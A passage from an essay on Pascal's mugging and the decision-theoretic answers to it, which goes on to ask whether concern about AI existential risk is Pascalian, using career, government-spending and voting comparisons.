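C × N / (N + C).

The first few days are worth almost 1 each, but the total value of any number of days stays below C. Pascal's credence in the mugger is 10⁻¹⁶, so he keeps his wallet as long as C is below 10¹⁶. That many days is about 27 trillion years, so the limit would never affect an ordinary choice about his own life.

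A limit is harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake. If C is ten million lives, the formula values saving ten million people at 5 million and saving all eight billion people on Earth at 9.99 million. Someone who follows it would rather save ten million people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving everybody. Raising C to a trillion lives avoids this result but allows the mugger's offer to be worth more. If we think there is a one in ten billion chance that he is telling the truth, he can now offer up to 100 lives in expectation for five dollars.

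Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that if value has a limit, how much good we can do here depends on what happens in places we can't affect. Suppose C is still ten million lives, and 990 million people have already lived well in a distant galaxy. If their lives count towards the limit, saving one person here is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would be if that galaxy were empty.

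A limit on value can even favor long shots. In one of their examples, the historians of a utopia are almost sure that its past was happy too, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the past was happy, the world is already so close to the limit that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. Helping people adds much more if the horrors happened, because the world is then further from the limit. The utopians may therefore have to choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, over one that helps everyone if it is false.

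The mugger can also make threats instead of promises, as Yudkowsky's original mugger did. To refuse him, the victim then needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, because an additional year of misery doesn't seem less bad when many others have come before it.

Many economists instead let value grow forever, but say that people facing a risk should maximise expected utility, where utility approaches a limit as value rises. Limiting either value or utility has strange implications. Suppose a coin toss brings ten billion years of happiness on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If ten billion years is already very close to the limit, it would be a mistake to accept one more second of misery on tails in return for 10⁸⁰ years of happiness on heads.

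### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. If Pascal ignores anything less likely than one in a billion, he can ignore a mugger whose chance of telling the truth is 10⁻¹⁶, whatever the mugger promises.

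The problem with ignoring small probabilities is that anyone can make a large risk look small by dividing it up. Suppose a dam above a town has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting in the next century. The chance that it bursts in any given minute is about 1 in 5 billion. An engineer who ignores probabilities below one in a billion, and decides each minute whether to check the pressure gauge, will never check it.

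A defender of the threshold can reply that the engineer should judge her plan as a whole. If she never checks the gauge for a century, she accepts a 1% risk, which is far above the threshold. If Pascal met a new mugger every day for 80 years, the chance that even one was honest would be only about 3 in a trillion. This reply distinguishes the dam from the mugger, but the verdict then depends on how people divide the work. If engineers watch the dam in five-minute turns, the risk during each turn is just under one in a billion, so each engineer can ignore it.

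Monton also uses the length of a life to argue for ignoring tiny probabilities, as Wilkinson (2020) explains in *In defense of fanaticism*. People often defend expected value by arguing that someone who repeats a gamble often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value. Monton replies that we live only once, and not long enough to repeat a gamble with tiny odds that many times. Wilkinson thinks this is a good reason for caution when people choose for themselves, but a weaker one in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. If eight billion people each took a separate gamble with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance every day for 80 years, there would be a 2% chance that at least one succeeded.

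Wilkinson's reply works for lottery tickets, which can win or lose separately. It doesn't work for the mugger, because all 230 trillion payments will fail if nobody has magic powers from the Seventh Dimension.

Ignoring small probabilities also causes trouble when outcomes are divided finely. Imagine a raffle in which each of ten million tickets wins a slightly different prize worth about $1,000. If we ignore every outcome with a probability below one in a million, we ignore all the prizes and conclude that a ticket is worthless. Monton can break ties by preferring an option that is at least as good whatever happens and sometimes better. But suppose another raffle's prizes are each worth about a dollar, except that one ticket wins slightly more than it would in the first raffle. Neither raffle is at least as good as the other whatever happens, so the tie-breaker doesn't apply.

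Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two extremes, except to break ties. This gives a sensible value for the raffle and still lets us dismiss the mugger. But the threshold causes odd results. If it is 1 in 100,000, a chance just above that of saving one life beats a chance just below it of saving 10⁸⁰ lives. The rule also still favors long shots above the threshold, so someone who follows it would give up a certainty of saving a billion lives for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving a large enough number.

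Smith argues that we need a threshold because people can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision. All sides agree that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so a usable rule must also let us ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson answers that a threshold rule needs the same tolerance. If we may ignore probabilities below some number, we may also ignore those below twice that number, then three times, and eventually all of them. Smith's preferred version sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely outcome whenever a gamble has finitely many outcomes. This avoids the problem that opponents of fanaticism have with ordinary gambles, but it also means the rule wouldn't protect Pascal from a mugger who makes a single promise.

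According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects us in cases like the mugging, although she denies that it defeats the case for caring about the far future. The protection depends on knowing whether the chance that the mugger is telling the truth falls below the threshold for discounting. Pascal has no evidence that this chance is 10⁻¹⁶ rather than one in a hundred million, and if it is the latter, a threshold of one in a billion doesn't let him dismiss the offer.

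### Doubting claims of great influence

Pascal would be safe if his credence fell at least as fast as the mugger's promises grew, but in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue he can't justify a formula with that result. The economist Robin Hanson suggested the justification that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should suspect a mistake.

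Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) turns this idea into a "leverage penalty". Suppose at most ten people can share sole responsibility for any event, and at most ten such events can settle a person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a 100/N chance of deciding the fate of N people. Multiplying this by N gives at most 100 expected lives, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

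The penalty can also cover Bostrom's mugger, who offers happy days to Pascal himself. Almost all the days of such a long life would come after the mugging, so Pascal should be surprised to find himself at the one moment that determines whether he gets them. If the mugger offers only 10¹⁸ days, disbelief may be enough to justify refusing, without the penalty. Yudkowsky would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers, so the offer's expected value is less than one happy day.

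The leverage penalty alone doesn't justify refusing to pay the mugger. If someone's credence in saving N lives is exactly 1/N, paying five dollars saves one life in expectation, which is still well worth the money. Yudkowsky therefore adds the usual penalty for complicated stories. If there is only a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that anyone has magic powers, even an expected saving of 100 lives shrinks to 10⁻¹⁴ of a life.

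He worries that the leverage penalty could make some true claims impossible to believe. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The victim starts with a credence of about one in a googolplex that he will, and the stranger responds by opening a fiery hole in the sky. She should be impressed, but she still can't believe that he will save that many people. The chance that her brain has malfunctioned and invented the scene is far higher than one in a googolplex, so nothing she sees could be strong enough evidence.

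The same thing could happen in science. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a physicist finds simple equations that perfectly explain measurements of dark energy. Her colleague notices that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Humans alive today could then decide whether those people ever exist. The colleague concludes that the equations must be false, however well they fit the measurements.

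Smaller numbers don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky estimates, very roughly, that the galaxies we could reach might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. If the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far decide whether that happens, the leverage penalty gives their position a prior probability of around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, as much as someone gets from seeing 226 coin tosses, and ordinary experience provides far more.

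The victim may also act sensibly even if she can't believe the stranger. Suppose he promises to save N lives, her initial credence in his story is 1/N, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. Her credence rises to a billion divided by N, so paying him saves a billion lives in expectation. This number would be the same if he had promised to save far more people, because it depends only on the strength of the evidence.

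Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that she would hand over five dollars while remaining almost certain it will do no good. If he saw the sky open, he would rather conclude that his original probability was wrong. He admits this breaks the normal rules for updating credences, but thinks it is reasonable for people who can't foresee everything their beliefs imply. The stranger would have to produce the evidence, though, not just ask him to imagine it.

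The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger is to be extremely confident that he is lying or mistaken. It concedes that people whose credences shrink as the stakes grow might still take some long shots.

### Shrinking rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts with the more familiar problem of comparing review scores in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. He describes how the website BeerAdvocate handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging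 4.75 give 4.70.

Karnofsky wants people to treat estimates of how much good they can do in the same way. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose experience suggests that the value of our actions follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone gives us an estimate X, whose error has a standard deviation of s. The adjusted estimate is

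X / (1 + s²).

The adjustment hardly changes a precise estimate but shrinks a very rough one almost to zero. Karnofsky assumes that the error in the mugger's claim, s, is as large as the claimed value, X, so the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²).

| Claimed value X | Adjusted value if the error is 1 | Adjusted value if the error is X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
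| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

In the last column, the mugger does worse by promising more. By contrast, even if someone thinks the mugger's claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiplies the promised payoff by 0.0001, the result still grows with the promise, so a large enough promise will persuade her to pay.

Shrinking estimates makes sense in general because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. Suppose 100 charities each have a true value of 1, and our estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.5 on average, so if we choose that charity and believe the number, we will be disappointed. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as an earlier proposal for dealing with it.

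The adjustment works against the mugger only if the error grows with the claim. Otherwise, bigger claims still count for more, as the middle column of the table shows. The result also depends on using a bell curve. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord agrees with adjusting estimates but says a bell curve is the wrong distribution for the mugger's case.

Under a bell curve, very large values are practically impossible. In January 2009 the pilot Chesley Sullenberger landed an airliner on the Hudson River after it lost power, and all 155 people on board survived. If the value of people's actions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one life saved, the chance of an action saving 155 lives would be less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. A distribution that allows for rare but enormous effects fits the world better, and with some such distributions, a claim doesn't count for less because it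 is bigger.

Karnofsky doesn't claim to know the right distribution. He says that "reference classes are debatable" and that he trusts his intuition more than a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. Someone judging a promise of magic has very little idea what to compare it with.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that all the ways of avoiding the mugger's conclusion are worse than accepting it. In his main example, someone can either spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. Her donation to the research has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many happy people to exist. Wilkinson thinks that funding the research is better, and that it would still be better if the number of people were finite but large enough.

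Wilkinson calls the general view fanaticism. For any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain good. Wilkinson agrees that this seems absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

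One of Wilkinson's arguments is that it is inconsistent to reverse a choice just because all the stakes are multiplied by the same number. But if value has an upper limit of ten million lives, a 90% chance of saving 2,000 people is better than saving 1,000 for certain, while a 90% chance of saving 200 million is worse than saving 100 million for certain. Ignoring small probabilities avoids this inconsistency, but makes an imperceptible change in probability matter more than almost any change in the number of lives.

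His most surprising argument concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose we can either save one life for certain or take a one in a million chance of saving an enormous number. Suppose also that we are hugely uncertain how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley. Saving one life lifts the world's total value to a given level only if the total would otherwise fall just short, which is extremely unlikely. The gamble, if it succeeds, can lift the total to that level from far below. With the right kind of uncertainty, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching each level, so even someone who rejects expected value should take it.

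If archaeologists could tell us exactly how much good there was, people who reject fanaticism would save the one life whatever the answer, because their choice can't change the past. So they must take the gamble today while knowing that any answer would make them regret it. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

Fanatics have a similar problem, though. In the St Petersburg gamble, there is a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Whatever prize a fanatic wins, she would rather give it back and play again, and she knows this before she plays.

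Beckstead and Thomas also show that fanaticism about finite rewards leads back to Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of a big enough finite reward is better than a guaranteed good, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better still. They imagine descendants of ours who have finished developing technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These people could build a utopia, but if they were fanatics they would probably use nearly all their resources to look for infinite value, and they would not stop unless they became completely certain that it was impossible.

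### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas use a story about a bargain with the devil to show why it is so hard to find a comfortable answer. Suppose you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99%. If you accept, he offers ten times as many years again for another 1% cut in the probability, and so on. (In the original, each trade cuts the probability by only 0.1%, and there are 50,000 trades.)

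| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 90% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0000002% |

You start with a guaranteed year of life. Each trade looks excellent, because it offers ten times as much life for a slightly lower chance of getting it. But after 2,000 trades, you have only about 2 chances in a billion of living past tonight.

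There are three ways to respond. You can be reckless, which is close to what Wilkinson calls fanatical, and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. You can be timid and refuse one of the trades, even if the devil offers to multiply the years by a trillion instead of ten. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If you also preferred the first ticket to the last, you could pay a little for every trade, pay again to get the first ticket back, and end up with the same ticket and less money.

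A person who puts a limit on value is timid. If her limit is the 10¹⁶ happy days from earlier, she makes 16 trades and refuses the next, even though it would give her ten times as many years and lower the probability only from 85% to 84%. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion is also timid, but his rule takes effect too late to help. He makes all 2,000 trades and would first refuse the 2,062nd.

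Refusing even one trade is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. This is clearly better, because its only downside is a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer person. She then offers to raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, it was right to give up a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people for a 9.9% chance of saving far more, which is the kind of trade that a timid person sometimes refuses.

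Being unsure whether value has a limit may not help either. Suppose someone is 99% confident that it does and 1% confident that it doesn't, and she weighs the two theories by their probabilities. The unlimited theory's contribution to her calculation still grows without limit, so the mugger can offset her doubt by adding about two zeros to his promise. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason not to weigh moral theories this way. She could instead follow the theory she finds most probable.

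### Tiny odds and poor evidence

Hanson's and Karnofsky's proposals are about how much to believe when nobody has given us reliable odds. They don't determine where to stop trading with the devil, because that story gives the exact probability for each ticket. The mugger differs from the honest lottery described earlier in the same way. Both offer a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for one, but only the lottery's odds are known.

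| Answer | Honest lottery | Mugger |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on value (below 10¹⁶ days) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignoring tiny probabilities | Refuse | Refuse |
| Leverage penalty | Buy, if there is strong enough evidence that the prize is real | Refuse, unless he provides evidence |
| Karnofsky's adjustment | Buy | Refuse |
| Fanaticism with expected value | Buy | Pay |

Limiting value and ignoring probabilities below a threshold both work because the odds are tiny, regardless of how well anyone has measured them. But Pascal can rely on either only if he knows the odds are tiny.

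The leverage penalty and Karnofsky's adjustment both rely on the mugger's evidence being poor and on a prior belief that such enormous effects are rare. Under either one, a tiny probability still counts in full when the evidence for it is good enough.

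## Is concern about AI doom a Pascal's mugging?

These answers matter for AI only if worrying about AI doom resembles handing a wallet to Pascal's mugger. Many critics say it does, though not all for the same reason.

### The accusation

The best evidence for the critics comes from Bostrom, who wrote the dialogue between Pascal and the mugger. In his work on existential risk, he estimates that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ lives even without space colonisation or minds that run on computers. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth

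10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

lives, or a hundred million. When he does include computer minds, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Someone who had to choose between that reduction and saving a billion people from certain death should apparently let them die. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates are inflated. But even if the first one is a thousand times too high, the millionth of a percentage point is still worth 100,000 lives.

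Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents every life that might have followed, then existential risk should always be everyone's top priority, which reminds them of Pascal's wager. A 1% risk to people alive today isn't tiny, but they object to that estimate on different grounds, because they see no method behind it.

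Cory Doctorow compares worrying about AI doom to Pascal's wager in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), an essay on his blog Pluralistic. He writes that when he shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, Bengio kept insisting that the mere possibility of superhuman machines doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow asks in reply, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build superhuman AI. If another $3 trillion doesn't produce it, he argues, someone can always say that the next trillion might.

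This argument works better against the companies building AI than against Bengio, who wants to spend money on preventing harm. Bengio could also find out that he was wrong, because he would have good reason to worry less if AI stopped improving, or improved for decades without serious trouble. But Doctorow is right that a possibility isn't a probability, since almost anything is possible, including the mugger's story.

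### "The probability isn't tiny"

People who defend the concern usually reply that a Pascal's mugging requires a tiny probability and that those who worry about AI don't claim one. Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He admits that this principle could prohibit almost anything if someone claims a big enough disaster. A NASA manager made a similar complaint the day before *Challenger* exploded, when he asked the engineers whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch. But Price thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

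He suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to how much risk we might accept. If there are 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by AI, 0.38%, is 38,000 times as high, though developing AI is a much bigger undertaking than one flight.

Yudkowsky, who invented the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, later regretted the name because people had begun to use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes. In his view, Pascal's wager fails because the probability is low, and high stakes alone are no reason to reject an argument. He also says he rejects multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes for existential risk. He expects people living now to find actions with a reasonable chance of affecting the whole future, so they don't need to rely on tiny chances.

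Bentham's Bulldog wrote *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* after readers called his argument about insects a mugging. He had argued that even a 10% chance that insects feel intense pain matters enormously, because there are so many of them. He replies that if we could ignore 10% risks, it would be fine to play Russian roulette with a gun that had more than ten chambers. He also says he has never heard anyone call the worry that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear a Pascal's wager. He suspects people make the accusation mainly when a conclusion would require them to change their lives.

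People guard against risks much smaller than 10% without considering it a Pascal's mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to devastate the planet, although the chance that one hits us this century is about one in a million or less. If these precautions are sensible, a risk of one in a million isn't too small to take seriously.

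But airlines have records of millions of flights, and astronomers can count asteroids. These examples are a good answer to people who say the probability of doom is too small to bother with, but not to people who say nobody knows what it is.

### The chance of making a difference

Even if p(doom) is high, it doesn't follow that a particular person should do anything about it. Imagine that God will toss a fair coin at the end of time, sending all 10²² people to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet, and you think there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he can. This is a Pascal's mugging even though the probability of hell is 50%, because the chance that giving him your wallet would change the outcome is tiny.

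The stranger is right about the 50%, but it is no reason to pay him. It is the baseline risk, meaning the probability of the catastrophe if you do nothing. What matters for your decision is your marginal impact, meaning how much you change that probability. Since the coin might land heads anyway, paying him lowers the probability of hell by only half of 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of people you save is

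½ × 10⁻²⁰ × 10²² = 50,

and this is a mugging for the same reason that Bostrom's is.

Baseline risk still matters because it limits the marginal impact any action can have. If the probability of doom is one in a billion, no action can lower it by more than that. A high baseline allows a large marginal impact but doesn't guarantee one.

The strength of the reply "p(doom) is high" therefore depends on who is deciding. If a critic says the US government would be falling for a mugging, citing a 10% risk is a fairly good answer, because most people would agree that the government could reduce such a risk if it tried. They would be less sure that a 25-year-old could reduce it through their choice of career.

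### One career

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the marginal impact of one career. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, not counting future generations.

The simplest model in the post assumes that increasing the AI safety workforce from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points. Each extra career then lowers it by 0.10/9,650, or about 10 in a million, which is worth 80,000 lives. Another model assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 points and that each doubling of the workforce helps equally. The 351st person then lowers the risk by

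0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 50 in a million.

The post calls its own models extremely naive. They assume the risk is above 20% and use an old figure of 350 for the workforce. In the second model, a newcomer achieves only a tenth as much if ten times as many people already work in the field. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out a related mistake, dividing the whole field's achievements by the number of people in it. The first 500 researchers probably achieve more than the next 500, so someone joining now should expect to have less effect than the average.

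A sceptic can use her own numbers. If the risk is 1% and 10,000 extra careers would remove only a tenth of it, each career lowers the risk by one in 10 million, which saves 800 lives in expectation out of 8 billion people. According to the microdooms post, GiveWell's top charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so someone who gave them $5,000 a year for 40 years would save about 40 people. A career in AI safety saves more than that in expectation if it lowers the risk by more than 5 in a billion.

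Some people still think that devoting a career to AI risk is Pascalian. If a career lowers the risk by 10 in a million, there is a 99.999% chance that it won't affect whether the catastrophe happens. A person might spend an afternoon on such odds but not her whole working life. Others reply that soldiers and campaigners against nuclear weapons accept similar odds, and nobody thinks they have been tricked. But many of them have never thought about their odds, so their example doesn't show that the odds are good enough.

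The odds are better for the field as a whole. Yudkowsky says a project is Pascalian only if the entire effort has a tiny chance of success, because each worker on any large project contributes only a small part of that chance. If 10,000 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, their combined work has a one in ten chance of preventing a catastrophe, although each person adds only one in 100,000. Payments to the mugger don't add up in this way, and careers in AI safety do so only if 10,000 people could lower the risk by anything close to 10 points. The post assumes they could but gives no evidence.

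### One government

Governments can do more than one person can, and they already put prices on risks to life. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they make safety rules. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) points out that, at that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

Suppose the US government could spend $10 billion on a programme that lowers the probability of AI killing everyone by one in 10,000. In a population of 340 million, this would save 34,000 American lives in expectation, worth $340 billion at $10 million per life. The programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability by at least 3 in a million.

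It is much harder to know what the money would achieve. Jones starts by assuming a 1% risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Jones tries many other combinations of assumptions, and in most of them spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

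If the risk is below about 0.24% per decade and we keep Jones's other starting assumptions, the optimal spending in his equation falls to zero. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Spread evenly, these are about 0.4% and 0.05% per decade, so a government should spend money on prevention if it believes the experts but not if it believes the superforecasters. If prevention works much better than Jones assumes, so that a year's GDP would remove 99% of the removable risk, the threshold falls to about 0.04% per decade and the government should spend something in either case.

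Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, recommend that governments rely on this kind of cost-benefit analysis. They think the argument from future generations "overshoots" because it would also make governments demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept. Counting only present lives avoids this. At $10 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so lowering the risk to them by 10⁻¹⁶ is worth 34 cents.

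Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They accept that no past frequencies support these figures, but argue that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because many precautions are worthwhile as long as the risk exceeds some low value.

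### Voting

People vote even though one vote has only a tiny chance of making a difference. In an election with 10 million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is roughly between one in 10 million and one in a million, depending on how close the race is. Suppose the better party would make each of 15 million citizens $1,000 better off. Even at one in 10 million, a vote for that party has an expected value of $1,500 to the country, although the voter herself can expect to gain only a hundredth of a cent.

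If a small probability were enough to make an action Pascalian, that would be a reason not to vote. But voting differs from the mugging because the odds of deciding the result fall as the stakes rise. In a country a hundred times as big, a hundred times as many people would benefit, but each vote would be about a hundred times less likely to decide the result, so it would still be worth about $1,500. The mugger can raise the stakes without lowering the odds nearly as much.

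When we count only present lives, nobody can inflate the stakes of AI doom in that way, because there are only 8 billion people. But we have no record of how often researchers prevent catastrophes, as we do of how often elections are close. Work on AI also takes much more time than voting. If a career of 80,000 hours has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, each hour has a chance of about 1 in 8 billion, which is 800 times lower than the chance that an hour spent voting decides an election. With 8 billion lives at stake, each hour of work still saves about one life in expectation.

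The comparison may not persuade the many people who vote out of duty, or because democracy works only if most people take part. They would vote even if they knew their vote wouldn't decide anything.

### Actions that may raise the risk

Unlike a voter, who knows which party her vote helps, someone trying to make AI safer may make it more dangerous. Another comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* lists several ways this could happen. Warnings about powerful AI may have led people to found DeepMind and OpenAI, which then sped up AI development. Safety research could make politicians too confident, and it could fix small failures that would otherwise have frightened people into taking proper precautions. Researchers may also publish impressive ideas that would be better kept secret, because doing so helps their careers.

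Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk". A reader of their essay replies that it is hard to be confident of this if nobody can say how large the risk is.

The marginal impact of a career is therefore the difference between two probabilities:

| Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Chance of causing it | Present lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
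| 10 in a million | 0 | 80,000 |
| 10 in a million | 9 in a million | 8,000 |
| 10 in a million | 10 in a million | 0 |
| 10 in a million | 11 in a million | −8,000 |

The post that prompted the comment accepts that safety work may have bad side effects, but argues that they would have to be very bad to outweigh the value of reducing a real risk of extinction, because so much is at stake. This argument fails if the side effect is a higher risk of extinction, because the same lives are at stake on both sides. Adding trillions of future people would worsen the last row of the table by as much as it improved the second row.

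The problem resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, since in both cases trying to avoid a disaster might cause it. But while we have no evidence about whether a god who punishes people for wagering on him is more or less likely than one who rewards them, we can learn something about the side effects of safety work. For example, historians can find out why people founded AI companies, and funders can avoid research that makes AI more powerful as well as safer.

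Side effects are a much bigger problem for arguments that depend on tiny changes in risk. Someone who thinks a law would reduce the risk from 10% to 5% can overlook a side effect of one percentage point and still be right to support it. But if the argument relies on Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, she has to know the combined effect of everything else her action does to within one part in 100 million, and nobody can know that about a law or a research project.

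### Tiny or unknowable?

Some critics say both that the probability of doom is tiny and that nobody can estimate it. These claims conflict, because without any way to estimate the probability, nobody can know that it is one in a billion rather than one in ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this mistake. They say that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but that we can't know. Yet they also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary, and it is hard to see how they could know this without some idea of how large the risk is or what the restrictions would achieve.

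A better version of the complaint doesn't require the probability to be tiny. Some sceptics who mention Pascal mean that governments shouldn't change the law because of an argument with no track record. If an argument about AI, like Pascal's wager, would reach the same conclusion whether the probability were 10% or one in a trillion, then the conclusion depends only on the stakes, and it doesn't matter how anyone estimated the probability.

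Rough guesses can have nearly the same effect. Suppose someone has no idea how much a project would lower the risk of extinction. She gives a 90% chance to a reduction of one in a billion and a 10% chance to one in 10,000. The average is about one in 100,000, or 80,000 lives, and almost all of it comes from the 10% she made up. If she had said 1% instead, the average would be about one in a million, or 8,000 lives. She has no evidence for choosing between 10% and 1%, but either makes the project look extremely worthwhile.

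We can test an argument by working out how low the probability would have to be to change its conclusion, and then asking whether anyone could tell if it was that low. The $10 billion programme stops being worthwhile if it lowers the risk by less than 3 in a million. A critic might argue that its effect would be smaller than that, perhaps because companies would ignore it or move abroad. But the same $10 billion could save 2 million people through GiveWell's charities, so if we count 10¹⁶ future lives, the programme is the better choice if it lowers the risk by more than 2 in 10 billion. It is hard to imagine any evidence that could show whether it lowers the risk by that much.

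| Argument | Chance that acting makes the difference | When the conclusion changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Bostrom's mugger | 10⁻¹⁶ | Never, if he can promise more |
| AI doom is possible, so we must prevent it | Not stated | Never |
| Reduce the risk by a millionth of a percentage point for the sake of 10¹⁶ future lives | 1 in 100 million | Only at probabilities too small to estimate |
| Choose a career in AI safety for the sake of people alive today | Perhaps 1 in 100,000 | Below about 5 in a billion, compared with giving to charity |
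| Spend $10 billion on prevention for the sake of Americans alive today | Perhaps 1 in 10,000 | Below about 3 in a million |

Bostrom's calculation fits the pattern of a Pascal's mugging because it combines a tiny probability that nobody can check with stakes large enough to make up for it. The argument from mere possibility is closer to Pascal's wager, because it doesn't need any particular probability. Doctorow's accusation is fair against what Bengio said on stage, if Doctorow reported it correctly, but not against everyone who worries about AI.

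The argument for a career in AI safety is harder to classify. The chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe is small, but no smaller than many chances that people act on. However, that estimate comes from models with made-up inputs, and a critic who thinks the whole field has almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe can reasonably call the career Pascalian.

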